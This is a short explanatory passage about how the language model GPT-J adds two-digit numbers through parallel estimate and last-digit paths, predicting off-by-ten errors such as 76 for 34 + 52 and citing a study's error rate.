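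The parallel paths lead to a prediction of this kind. If the rough estimate is too far off while the last-digit rule works, the answer should be wrong by 10 but end in the right digit. For example, an estimate that is too low would give 76 instead of 86 for 34 + 52. Forgetting a carry can't explain that answer, because the sum has no carries. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong, which is enough errors to check whether answers like 76 are common.
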